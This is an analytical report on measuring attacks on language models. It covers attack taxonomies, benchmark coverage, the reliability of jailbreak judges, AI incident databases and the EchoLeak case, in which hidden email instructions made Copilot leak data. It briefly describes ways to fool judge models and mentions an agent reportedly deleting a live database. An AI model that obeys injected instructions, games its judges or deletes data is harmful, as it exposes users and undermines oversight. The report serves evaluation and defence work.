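Splitting a category is fairly safe if the old one remains as a parent. Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing their largest catch-all category, for altered images, into four narrower ones. The new categories would need new identifiers, and the existing records could stay under the parent until someone re-examined them. All four new categories would fall in the same cell of the grid, so counts by cell would not change.

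Merging is simpler, because every record in the two old categories belongs in the new one. The old identifiers can point to it.

Moving a boundary between two categories does more damage, because categories in the old and new versions can then partly overlap, just as two companies' malware labels do. It is safest to treat a category with a new boundary as a new category. Curators also need to keep enough evidence to relabel old records. Damianakis and Psounis store the words that justify each PIAtlas label, so if they changed the rule for claims of authority, they could search for the affected records without rereading the whole collection.

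Some categories will fall out of use, and others may never be used. Iyer and colleagues included 106 for which they found no attack in any paper. Curators can retire a category that stays empty, but they should keep its identifier and definition public and never reuse the identifier. Otherwise, someone who looks up an old record will find the wrong definition and have no reason to doubt it.

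## What do malware labelling errors imply for attack benchmarks?

A benchmark for attacks on language models labels each test with the type of attack and whether it succeeded. Errors in the attack type can make a benchmark look broader than it is, or make a model seem to improve when only the mix of attacks has changed. Errors in judging success can be even larger. In one comparison, the reported success rate of a single attack ranged from 6 to 88 per cent, depending on which model judged the responses. Malware research suggests ways to limit both kinds of error, although deciding whether an attack worked is usually easier than naming a malware family.

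### What the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues used their grid of four targets and six techniques to check what public benchmarks test, concentrating on HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. HarmBench uses 18 methods to try to get models to carry out 510 harmful requests. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test whether assistants that use tools obey instructions hidden in the material they read.

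Each number below shows how many of the 507 attack categories fall in that cell. The letters mark the cells that HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) cover.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 78 H | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H | 0 | 13 |
| System or tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 I, A | 0 |
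| Information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 I, A | 13 |
| Service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks together cover six of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two. The total falls to four without the two cells where HarmBench has only two or three methods. Iyer and colleagues also checked three more jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which covered no new cells.

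The figure of six cells out of 24 looks low partly because of how the grid is divided. The benchmarks cover three of the four targets and five of the six techniques. The categories are also spread very unevenly across the cells. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 categories, or 81 per cent, and four of the uncovered cells contain none.

Iyer and colleagues object to weighting cells by their number of categories because that measures how much researchers have studied an attack, not how dangerous it is. They are right, but counting every cell equally doesn't measure danger either. A company that pays for each token its model produces may care a lot about attacks on its service, while someone testing whether a model gives dangerous advice may not care about them.

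The missing service row is still a gap. One published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stayed correct. A judge that read only the answers would record that attack as a failure, so a benchmark for this row would also have to measure tokens, time or cost.

Benchmarks that look alike under one taxonomy can also look different under another. InjecAgent and AgentDojo are indistinguishable in the grid, but Damianakis and Psounis found fake system formatting or similar spoofing in 94 per cent of AgentDojo's templates and 20 per cent of InjecAgent's. Social engineering appears in 89 per cent of AgentDojo's templates and none of InjecAgent's. A defence could therefore do well on one benchmark without being tested against the techniques that dominate the other.

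### What attackers tried in a competition

Damianakis and Psounis also compared their 4,663 benchmark templates with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could change their attacks after seeing how the defences responded. Several techniques were far more common in the competition than in the benchmarks, which suggests that a good benchmark score may be weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt.

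The benchmark average needs some care, though, because Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the templates, all made from five standard wrappers. The third column below excludes those templates, using the published shares for each benchmark.

| PIAtlas class | Benchmarks | Without Agent Security Bench | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
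| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |

The large differences in spoofing and obfuscation remain. Most of the difference in social engineering disappears, and it shrinks further when Damianakis and Psounis use human labels to correct the competition's figure to 59 per cent. The difference in output coercion reverses direction. So five wrappers, each repeated with 400 tool names, produced much of the apparent contrast.

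Caution is also needed because the percentages come from one competition about one kind of assistant, and the sample over-represents submissions that got the assistant to use its email tool. Only 1.4 per cent of the competition's distinct submissions succeeded, so the percentages show what competitors tried, which is not necessarily what worked. But a benchmark that almost never uses obfuscation is missing something that people try against a real defence.

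### When only the mix changes

Maple and colleagues warn that without a taxonomy, it is hard to tell whether a model has become more robust or the set of attacks has changed. Suppose two releases of a benchmark each contain 1,000 attacks, and we run the same model on both.

| Category | Success rate in both releases | Attacks in release 1 | Attacks in release 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain commands | 10% | 500 | 800 |
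| Obfuscated commands | 60% | 500 | 200 |
| Successful attacks overall | | 350 (35%) | 200 (20%) |

Overall attack success falls by 15 points although the model resists each category as well as before. The overall rate can fall even when the model gets worse. If the success rates in release 2 rose to 12 and 65 per cent, the overall rate would be 22.6 per cent, still well below 35.

The benchmark's makers can expose the problem by publishing the rate for each category. They can also calculate the total with fixed weights. If each category always counted for half, the worse model would score 38.5 per cent, and the total would change in the right direction.

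### Who decides whether an attack worked?

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule that matches refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the task, or a general-purpose language model given written instructions.

Refusal rules make some obvious mistakes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The rule counted this as a successful jailbreak because the warning contained none of the expected refusal phrases.

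Language models can judge such cases better, but they disagree with each other. Davis and colleagues gave three fairly small models from 2026 the same instructions for judging responses to I-GCG, an improved version of GCG. The reported success rates ranged from 6 to 88 per cent.

They reduced this range to 12 points by splitting the judgement into smaller steps. A model is given only the response and reconstructs the request it answers. In a separate query, a model writes five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. In a fresh query, a model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. Of the methods they tested, this one had the lowest average error against human labels, but it misses some successful attacks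 when the response contains too little detail to reconstruct the request.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. Precision is the share of a judge's "successful" verdicts that the majority agreed with, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the judge caught. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the attack success rate each judge would report.

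| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. That works well for the classifier, giving 44 per cent, because the classifier misses few successful attacks. For Phi it gives 29 per cent, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. Dividing by recall as well brings both to the true rate of 45 per cent, but only because precision and recall were measured on these same responses. They may differ on another set of attacks.

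The three general models are small and old, and Gao's untuned instructions may have hampered them. The classifier also had an advantage, because the responses came from the collection that HarmBench used to validate it. So the table is better evidence that judges can differ greatly than of how well today's best judges perform.

Other studies found that automated judges agreed much more closely with people. In a test of 100 prompts and responses described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts agreed with each other 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, the best judge, agreed with them 88 per cent of the time. *DoubtProbe* (2026) reports 99.1 per cent agreement among three experts on a sample with 50 responses from each attack type. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 98.3 per cent of the time.

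These are raw agreement rates, which can be high just because most responses have the same verdict. DoubtProbe also chose GPT-4o because it scored best on this sample, so GPT-4o may score a little lower on new responses. Even so, a good judge on a clear task can evidently come close to human experts.

Researchers also use different rules to judge the success of different attacks. *TRAP* (2026) describes the judges that come with several automated attack methods. AutoDAN's looks for refusal keywords, whereas those for PAIR, TAP and FlipAttack use a GPT-4 rating and count only the highest as a success. The keyword judge was more permissive in *TRAP*'s sample. A reader who compares the success rates published with each method is therefore partly comparing the judges.

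### Does a panel repeat the malware mistakes?

Benchmark makers could take a majority vote among several judges, as many malware researchers did with antivirus products. But some evidence suggests that judges, like antivirus products, make some of the same mistakes as each other.

Gao added a refusal sentence to the start of responses that the judges had correctly labelled harmful, and left the rest unchanged. This made the three general models reverse between 39 and 88 per cent of their verdicts. On a panel, those models could easily all make the same mistake. HarmBench's classifier reversed only 0.4 per cent, so a panel that mixes different kinds of judge might do better.

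*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a weakness shared by models from several companies, though the models were grading answers to questions, not judging attacks. Two large open models wrongly accepted an answer consisting only of the words "Thought process:" at rates as high as 60 to 90 per cent. The researchers trained judges that almost never made this mistake, so a shared weakness can sometimes be fixed.

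A majority vote can also fail because only one judge is accurate enough. In Gao's test, people counted about 270 responses as successful attacks. Phi caught 175 of them, Qwen2.5-7B caught 47 and Qwen2.5-3B caught 16. A majority needs a vote from at least one Qwen model, so it could catch at most 47 + 16 = 63, just over a third of what Phi caught alone. Majority voting failed in the same way on the JKDDoS malware, which only a few antivirus products could name.

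Researchers also sometimes leave out disputed cases. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an automated attack that unfolds over several messages, started with 300 conversations to test its candidate judges and discarded 21, apparently because of disagreements about them. On the remaining 279, the three judges had F1 scores of 86, 66 and 62 per cent. The share excluded was much smaller than in the malware collection that kept only 2,658 of 14,212 samples. Including the 21 conversations could change an attack success rate by seven percentage points at most.

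A more serious problem in ATTCK-R is that the same judge guides the attack and scores the result. If the judge consistently makes an error, the attacking model may learn to exploit it and appear to succeed. Testing a malware tool that counts antivirus votes is similarly circular when the reference labels also come from antivirus votes.

The researchers estimate that their judge counts 12 per cent of failures as successes and misses 15 per cent of successes. They put the resulting error in the attack success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. But if those error rates apply evenly, a true success rate of 90 per cent would appear as 0.85 × 90 + 0.12 × 10, or about 78 per cent. The error would be 2.5 points or less only for true success rates between about 35 and 54 per cent.

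The comparison with malware has limits. AVClass and similar tools use only other products' labels, while a model judge reads the response itself. The judge also chooses between just two labels, "successful" and "unsuccessful", so the right one is always available, even if every judge picks the wrong one. For nearly a fifth of the files in MOTIF, no antivirus product gave the right family name, so no vote could have found it. People can also check most responses by reading them, which takes far less work than reverse-engineering a program.

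None of these studies measured how often a panel of good judges is unanimous and wrong. Researchers could find out by having people label a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

### Rules for building a benchmark

The evidence supports five rules:

1. **Have experts label a sample independently of the judges.** TRAP's three annotators worked without seeing the automated verdicts, which stopped the judges from influencing them. Nobody should train or choose a judge on the sample that measures its accuracy. Davis and colleagues left out trained classifiers for this reason, because those classifiers had learned from the same human-labelled responses. The sample also has to be large enough within each category. If a judge agrees with people on 90 per cent of 50 responses, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

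2. **Keep disputed items and report them.** Suppose people agree that 120 of 300 attacks succeeded and cannot agree about another 21. The benchmark can report a success rate of 40 to 47 per cent. Dropping the 21 would give 43 per cent, with no sign that anyone had disagreed, and would remove the cases most likely to show up a weak judge.

3. **Merge near-duplicates before counting.** Damianakis and Psounis removed 423,876 exact copies from 868,374 records, and one family of datasets shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190 distinct instructions. Exact matching still left the 2,000 templates from Agent Security Bench, which distorted the comparison with the competition. The variants can stay in the test set, since a model may resist one wording and not another, but a group of them should count as one attack.

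4. **Date and version every label.** The record should include the model under test, the judge, its instructions and the score that counts as success. Davis and colleagues had to set their own threshold for StrongREJECT's scoring rubric because the original has none. The makers should also keep the responses, so that they can run a new judge on old responses and separate a change of judge from a change in the model.

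5. **Give results and judge errors for each category.** Otherwise, a change in the mix can look like progress. The category labels need checking too. In Iyer and colleagues' review, Gemini's classifications were right for all 15 service attacks but only 11 of the 15 that sought information, so a result for the second category would be less reliable.

### How MLCommons selects attacks

MLCommons has adopted some of these rules. The draft version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark compared the safety of a model's responses with and without jailbreaks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls the difference the resilience gap. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results without naming the models.

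The same judge scored both sets of responses, so differences between judges can't affect the comparison. But the judge's errors don't cancel out if it does worse on responses to jailbreaks. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses rises from 10 to 40 per cent under attack, and the judge misses a tenth of the harmful responses to ordinary prompts but half of those to jailbreaks. The measured rate would rise from 9 to 20 per cent, an increase of 11 points instead of the true 30.

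Version 0.5 grouped its attacks mostly by informal labels. For version 0.7, Maple and colleagues set out a more systematic way to choose them:

1. They searched four academic databases, along with lists of attacks on GitHub, for material from 2015 to 2025.
2. They kept attacks that work in a single prompt and come with enough detail to classify. A separate route admits attacks that suddenly become prominent, for example through press coverage.
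3. They sorted the attacks by main mechanism into four broad families: small changes to wording, encoding, openly stated overrides or personas, and the arrangement of several pieces of text.
4. They put a representative set of mechanisms in the first of three tiers. Future benchmark results will cover this tier, while the other two are for wider research.

The makers plan to create several variants of each mechanism and document how they chose them. This should make the tests less dependent on one wording, as long as a mechanism with ten variants doesn't count ten times as much as a mechanism with one.

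The procedure handles categories and versions well. New attacks should go into new categories without changing the old ones, and results will be broken down by attack mechanism. MLCommons also wants to examine the judge's performance separately for each family of attacks, because an average can hide a family that the judge consistently misjudges.

The MLCommons approach is weaker on disputed cases. Maple and colleagues leave out prompts that combine mechanisms if none clearly dominates. This makes labelling more consistent, but it may remove many of the attacks that people actually use. PIAtlas gave nearly all the competition templates more than one class. It divides attacks differently from MLCommons, so this doesn't show how many templates MLCommons would exclude, but the number could be large.

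The selection also prioritises attacks with signs of quality such as numerical evidence of success. That evidence usually comes from a judge, so a permissive judge could help an attack get into the benchmark. Retesting candidate attacks with one judge whose accuracy has been checked would reduce this risk.

Outsiders may find it hard to check for near-duplicates, because Maple and colleagues avoid publishing exact prompt templates and recommend controlled access to the test material. Their caution is reasonable because the prompts could help attackers. CARO faced a similar choice about sharing its viruses, and here too qualified auditors would need access.

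MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February it released version 0.7, which set out a method but gave no benchmark results. Maple and colleagues explain that they had not yet measured how reliable the judge was for each kind of attack, so publishing results could have misled readers about how robust the models were.

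## How should incident databases record attacks on models?

Incident databases should keep separate, linked records for events that harmed someone, flaws in products, techniques, and individual attack inputs. People tend to lump these together, and most existing systems cover only one or two of them. As a result, an attack that is easy to find in one system may be missing from another, and their totals are counts of different things.

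An email that tells an employee's assistant, in white text, to forward a file can involve a sample, a technique, a flaw and an event. The sample, or attack input, is the exact email. The technique is hiding instructions in white text, which may work on other products too. The product has a flaw if the assistant obeys mail from outsiders. An event occurs only if the assistant sends somebody's file, and one flaw may lead to a hundred events or to none.

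### What each system records

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, records incidents, which its editors define as alleged harms or near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the 2020 paper that introduced the database, explains that incidents were deliberately given numbers but no titles, because descriptions change as people learn more and participants would struggle to agree on titles. Incidents now have titles too, which often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

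By 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a separate category, "issues", for these, and "variants" for events that closely resemble an incident already in the database.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger database built from news reports, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026. A language model sorts the news into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. Hazards cover a broad range, and entries for 9 and 10 November included Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast that AI would cost Germany 800,000 jobs.

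The OECD's common reporting framework of 2025 lists 29 criteria for incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the European Commission's draft form. The OECD asks more about how people were using the system, how independently it acted and who was affected, while the Commission concentrates on identifying the exact product and version.

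Other systems cover flaws, with CVE listing them individually and its companion, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorting them by type. The AI Vulnerability Database uses its own categories, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes as security, ethics and performance risks across the stages of a model's development. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues techniques, and its case studies show how particular attacks combined them.

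*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer database of 487 public reports about AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The database mixes several kinds of record but labels each one, showing separately how the case became public and whether it harmed a real person or organisation.

| System | Events | Flaws | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
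| AI Incident Database | Yes | Some, mainly as issues | No |
| OECD monitor | Yes | Some, as hazards | No |
| Agent Incident Registry | Yes | Yes | As labels |
| ATLAS | As case studies | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | No | Yes | No |
| CVE | No | Yes | No |
| CWE | No | Types only | No |

None of these systems is primarily a collection of attack inputs, so researchers who need those inputs depend on datasets such as the one Damianakis and Psounis released.

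### EchoLeak under several names

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. They sent an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and sent confidential data to an outside server, without the recipient having to click on anything.

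The researchers named the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

| Where | Name or number | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Aim Security | EchoLeak | "LLM Scope Violation" |
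| CVE | CVE-2025-32711, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" | "Ai command injection" |
| CWE, August 2025 | CWE-77 | Command injection |
| CWE, November 2026 | CWE-74 | Injection in general |
| AI Incident Database | Reports 5307 and 5329 | None shown |
| Agent Incident Registry | AIR-2025-0039 | Demonstrated, without known harm |

The CVE record for EchoLeak, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, does not contain the words "prompt injection", so a search for that phrase will miss it. Searching titles and descriptions for "EchoLeak" also fails, because the name appears only in the address of a linked web page. A search for "command injection", Preamble's original name for prompt injection, would return mostly irrelevant results, because in vulnerability lists the term usually refers to attacks on ordinary software.

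The weakness type also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77, but the current record lists CWE-74, the broader category that contains it. A count of flaws labelled CWE-77 would have included EchoLeak in August 2025 but not now.

The AI Incident Database has copies of the BleepingComputer article and of Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025). Both copies show a report number but no incident number, so a reader can't tell from them whether the editors count EchoLeak as an incident. Both articles explain how the attack worked, including that it arrived by email, which the CVE record leaves out.

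The sources also disagree about whether the attack was "real-world". The paper *EchoLeak* (2025) uses the term in its title, but Kumar and colleagues object that nobody documented harm to a customer. Both views are reasonable, because the product was in real use but the known attack was a demonstration. Separate fields for whether the product was in use and whether harm was documented would settle the disagreement without anyone having to define "real-world".

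EchoLeak was a new flaw that used a familiar technique. It was the first known flaw of its kind in Copilot that required no click, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A database that doesn't separate flaws from techniques has to list EchoLeak as either new or a duplicate.

### What a CVE number can carry

A CVE number can identify a particular flaw in an AI product, and its record can name the product and its maker, link to the maker's announcement, and include assessments by several organisations. Microsoft scored the severity of EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST scored it at 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage could extend beyond Copilot and that an attacker could alter some data, and NIST did not. CISA recorded no known exploitation.

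The version field in the record for the Copilot flaw contains only a dash. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no update to install and no version number to check. They therefore can't use the CVE number to find out whether a machine still needs a fix, which is one of the main practical uses of such numbers, but people can still use it to refer to the flaw.

A weakness that patches can't remove fits less well. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it, and OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have publicly said the same. Copilot's later history is consistent with this. In June 2026, the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) listed CVE-2026-42824, another flaw that let attackers steal data through prompt injection. The OECD's *Microsoft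 Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one more, which Microsoft patched in August.

Each fix closed one route to the data, but the model still failed to separate instructions from data. A CVE number for that failure would apply to almost every product built on a language model, and no single maker could close the entry. The failure is better recorded as a type of weakness. CWE has had an entry for it, CWE-1427, since 2024, although the EchoLeak record does not use it.

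Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the underlying weakness persists even when companies update their models against a particular jailbreak. Giving every successful wording a CVE number would therefore fill the list with samples of the same weakness. A CVE number makes sense when a company can name the product affected and say what it changed to fix the flaw.

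### One event, several records

Duplicate reports are common. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidate records. They merged 115 duplicates, or 19 per cent, leaving 487 records in the registry. Software flagged possible matches using shared identifiers, sources, dates and similar titles, and a person reviewed every one.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the OECD's monitor automatically groups news articles within a rolling four-day window. If journalists return to an incident months or years later, the monitor can list it again as a new event.

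Matching entries between databases is harder still. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page lists Incident 1218, dated 4 July 2025, in which a flaw allegedly let people read files without leaving an entry in the audit log. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) appears to describe the same flaw, but has a different title and is dated 20 August. Someone who matched the databases by title and date would count them as two incidents.

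A single entry can also cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, and the researchers estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold.

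### Do people classify incidents alike?

People often disagree about categories even when they read the same reports. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.56 on the level of risk under EU law and only 0.31 on the severity of harm. Ten incidents is a small sample, although the severity score draws on ten ratings for each incident.

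*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) tested labels for what organisations did after an incident. Two people and a language model independently labelled 300 records, using up to five labels for each. The model chose exactly the same set of labels as one person for 48 per cent of the records and as the other for 55 per cent. The two people agreed with each other less than either did with the model.

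*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports better agreement. Its author and a second expert sorted 20 incidents into six types of technical failure and agreed on all 20. The second expert had a disclosed connection to the author, and 20 incidents is again very few. Still, people probably agree more easily on which component failed than on how serious the harm was.

### What the law counts

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds that the law covers:

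- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but allows 72 hours for reporting, starting in January 2027. An earlier version of the act set its own thresholds, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York replaced them with California's wording, which makes reports from the two states much easier to compare.

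The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, the deadline for reporting is 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU has postponed the act's duties for these systems until at least December 2027.

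Three cases show how the definitions differ:

| Case | OECD | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers demonstrate EchoLeak and harm nobody | Hazard | No | No |
| Criminals use a similar flaw to steal personal data | Incident | Possibly | No |
| A model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | Hazard | No | Yes |

The second case counts in the EU only if the product falls under the reporting duty and the theft breaches laws on fundamental rights. If both conditions hold, then of the second and third cases, the EU counts only the second and California only the third. Anyone converting one total into the other would have to go back to the facts of each case.

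Researchers may not be able to do that either. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires public disclosure of the reports. In the EU, the reports go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to combine or publish them.

### What a total measures

In the Agent Incident Registry, 38 per cent of records involved real harm, but this share depends mostly on the mix of records the curators happened to find. Only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations or flaws reported to the maker involved real harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker.

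A single prolific source can change the result. Of the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24 per cent involved real harm. Leaving out one security research site raises the figure to 31 per cent, because the site supplied 75 of them, none involving real harm.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses "incident" even more loosely. Of its 6,639 incidents, 342 come from a database of harms and controversies in the news. The other 6,297, about 95 per cent, come from lists of software vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability can be listed without having caused any harm.

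Even a consistent count would not measure how dangerous AI is. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the total can rise because people report a larger share of incidents, because they use AI more, or because each use becomes more likely to cause harm. If recorded incidents double while use triples and the share reported stays the same, each use has become a third less likely to cause harm.

### A record that can be revised

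An attack record should have a permanent identifier, a short set of observed facts, and classifications that anyone can revise without changing the facts. This is how EchoLeak might look:

| Part | Field | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | An arbitrary number that editors never reuse | 70415 (invented) |
| Facts | Kind of record | Flaw |
| | Product and version | Microsoft 365 Copilot, no public version number |
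| | Route | An email that Copilot retrieved |
| | Result | Data theft in a demonstration; no known victims by June 2025 |
| | Dates | Found in January 2025, fixed in May, public on 11 June |
| | Input | A hash, with the text under restricted access |
| Links | Other records | CVE-2025-32711, AIR-2025-0039, Reports 5307 and 5329 |
| Classifications | Weakness type | CWE-77 (August 2025), CWE-74 (by November 2026) |
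| | Severity | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NIST) |

Each fact needs a source, and each classification needs a date, a scheme and the name of whoever assigned it. The record can then include conflicting classifications, as it does with the two severity scores. If criminals later exploited the flaw, editors would create a new event record and link it to this one. The original would still correctly show that, in June 2025, nobody knew of any victims.

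The Agent Incident Registry already works partly this way. Its curators never reassign an identifier, and every record has a supporting quotation from a source. They also distinguish "unknown" from "no", so a report that doesn't mention a safeguard isn't counted as evidence that there was none. They flag 113 records as debatable on who or what acted. Depending on how these are resolved, the share of agents' actions that caused real harm, currently 33 per cent, could be anywhere between 27 and 42 per cent.

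### Cost and missing reports

One objection is that detailed records take too much work. Editors have to read every report, check for duplicates and look for facts that may not be public. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources do not show how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 cases, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all of them. Most fields in a long compulsory form would be blank, so it seems better to require only the kind of record, the product, the result, a date and a source.

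Language models could do much of the classifying. In MIT's test, Claude Opus 4.6 eventually matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five sets of categories. But the researchers had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others. Keeping the facts separate from the classifications makes mistakes easier to correct, because editors can rerun the classification with a better model.

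Under-reporting is harder to fix. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before an incident enters a public database. Someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If four in five of the incidents reaching each step passed it, only 26 per cent would enter the database. Attacks such as EchoLeak may be especially likely to go undetected, because the victim has no suspicious click to remember.

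The reports that databases receive are a skewed sample. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events and those reported in English. A better record layout can prevent double counting, but it can't add events that nobody reported.

An incomplete database can still reveal gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures that involved no attacker, including one in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database. The InjecAgent benchmark does not test for such failures, since all its cases involve an attacker, and we can see this gap without knowing how common the failures are.

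## What must AI companies exchange to recognise the same attack?

Two AI companies can tell whether they have found the same attack only if they exchange samples, along with details of the model, its settings and the judge that scored the results. A name or a success rate is not enough, and a hash matches only exact copies. Some companies already exchange jailbreaks privately. Outside researchers usually have to report a jailbreak to each company separately, if the company accepts such reports.

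### What companies exchange now

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Not in its public updates |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, 2024 | Anyone can submit; trusted contributors receive | Anonymised incidents | STIX 2.1, a standard for data on cyber threats |
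| FLARE-AI, 2026 | Anyone can submit; a few organisations receive | Flaws and incidents | JSON-LD, which software can read |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Companies and governments | Serious incidents and warning signs | None yet |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, share information about threats and vulnerabilities under a voluntary agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and used them to improve their safeguards. It doesn't mention how many jailbreaks they exchanged or describe any specific fix, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, ask for figures on how much members use the agreement. Both work in AI safety research, and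 Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to companies.

MITRE lists a wider range of participants in its scheme, including a bank and a telecoms company as well as Microsoft and Intel. MITRE (2024) adapted the scheme's data format from an existing cybersecurity standard, and the format can record details of the affected system and the attacker. Anonymising a report protects the company that sent it, but if that removes the product and version, recipients will find it harder to tell whether they have seen the same attack. MITRE (2025) planned to add reproducible vulnerability reports, which would help with this.

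FLARE-AI came out of a proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw can tell every affected company and give them time to fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Most forms recorded only the model's name or left other details to free text. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the mode (such as extended thinking) and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product.

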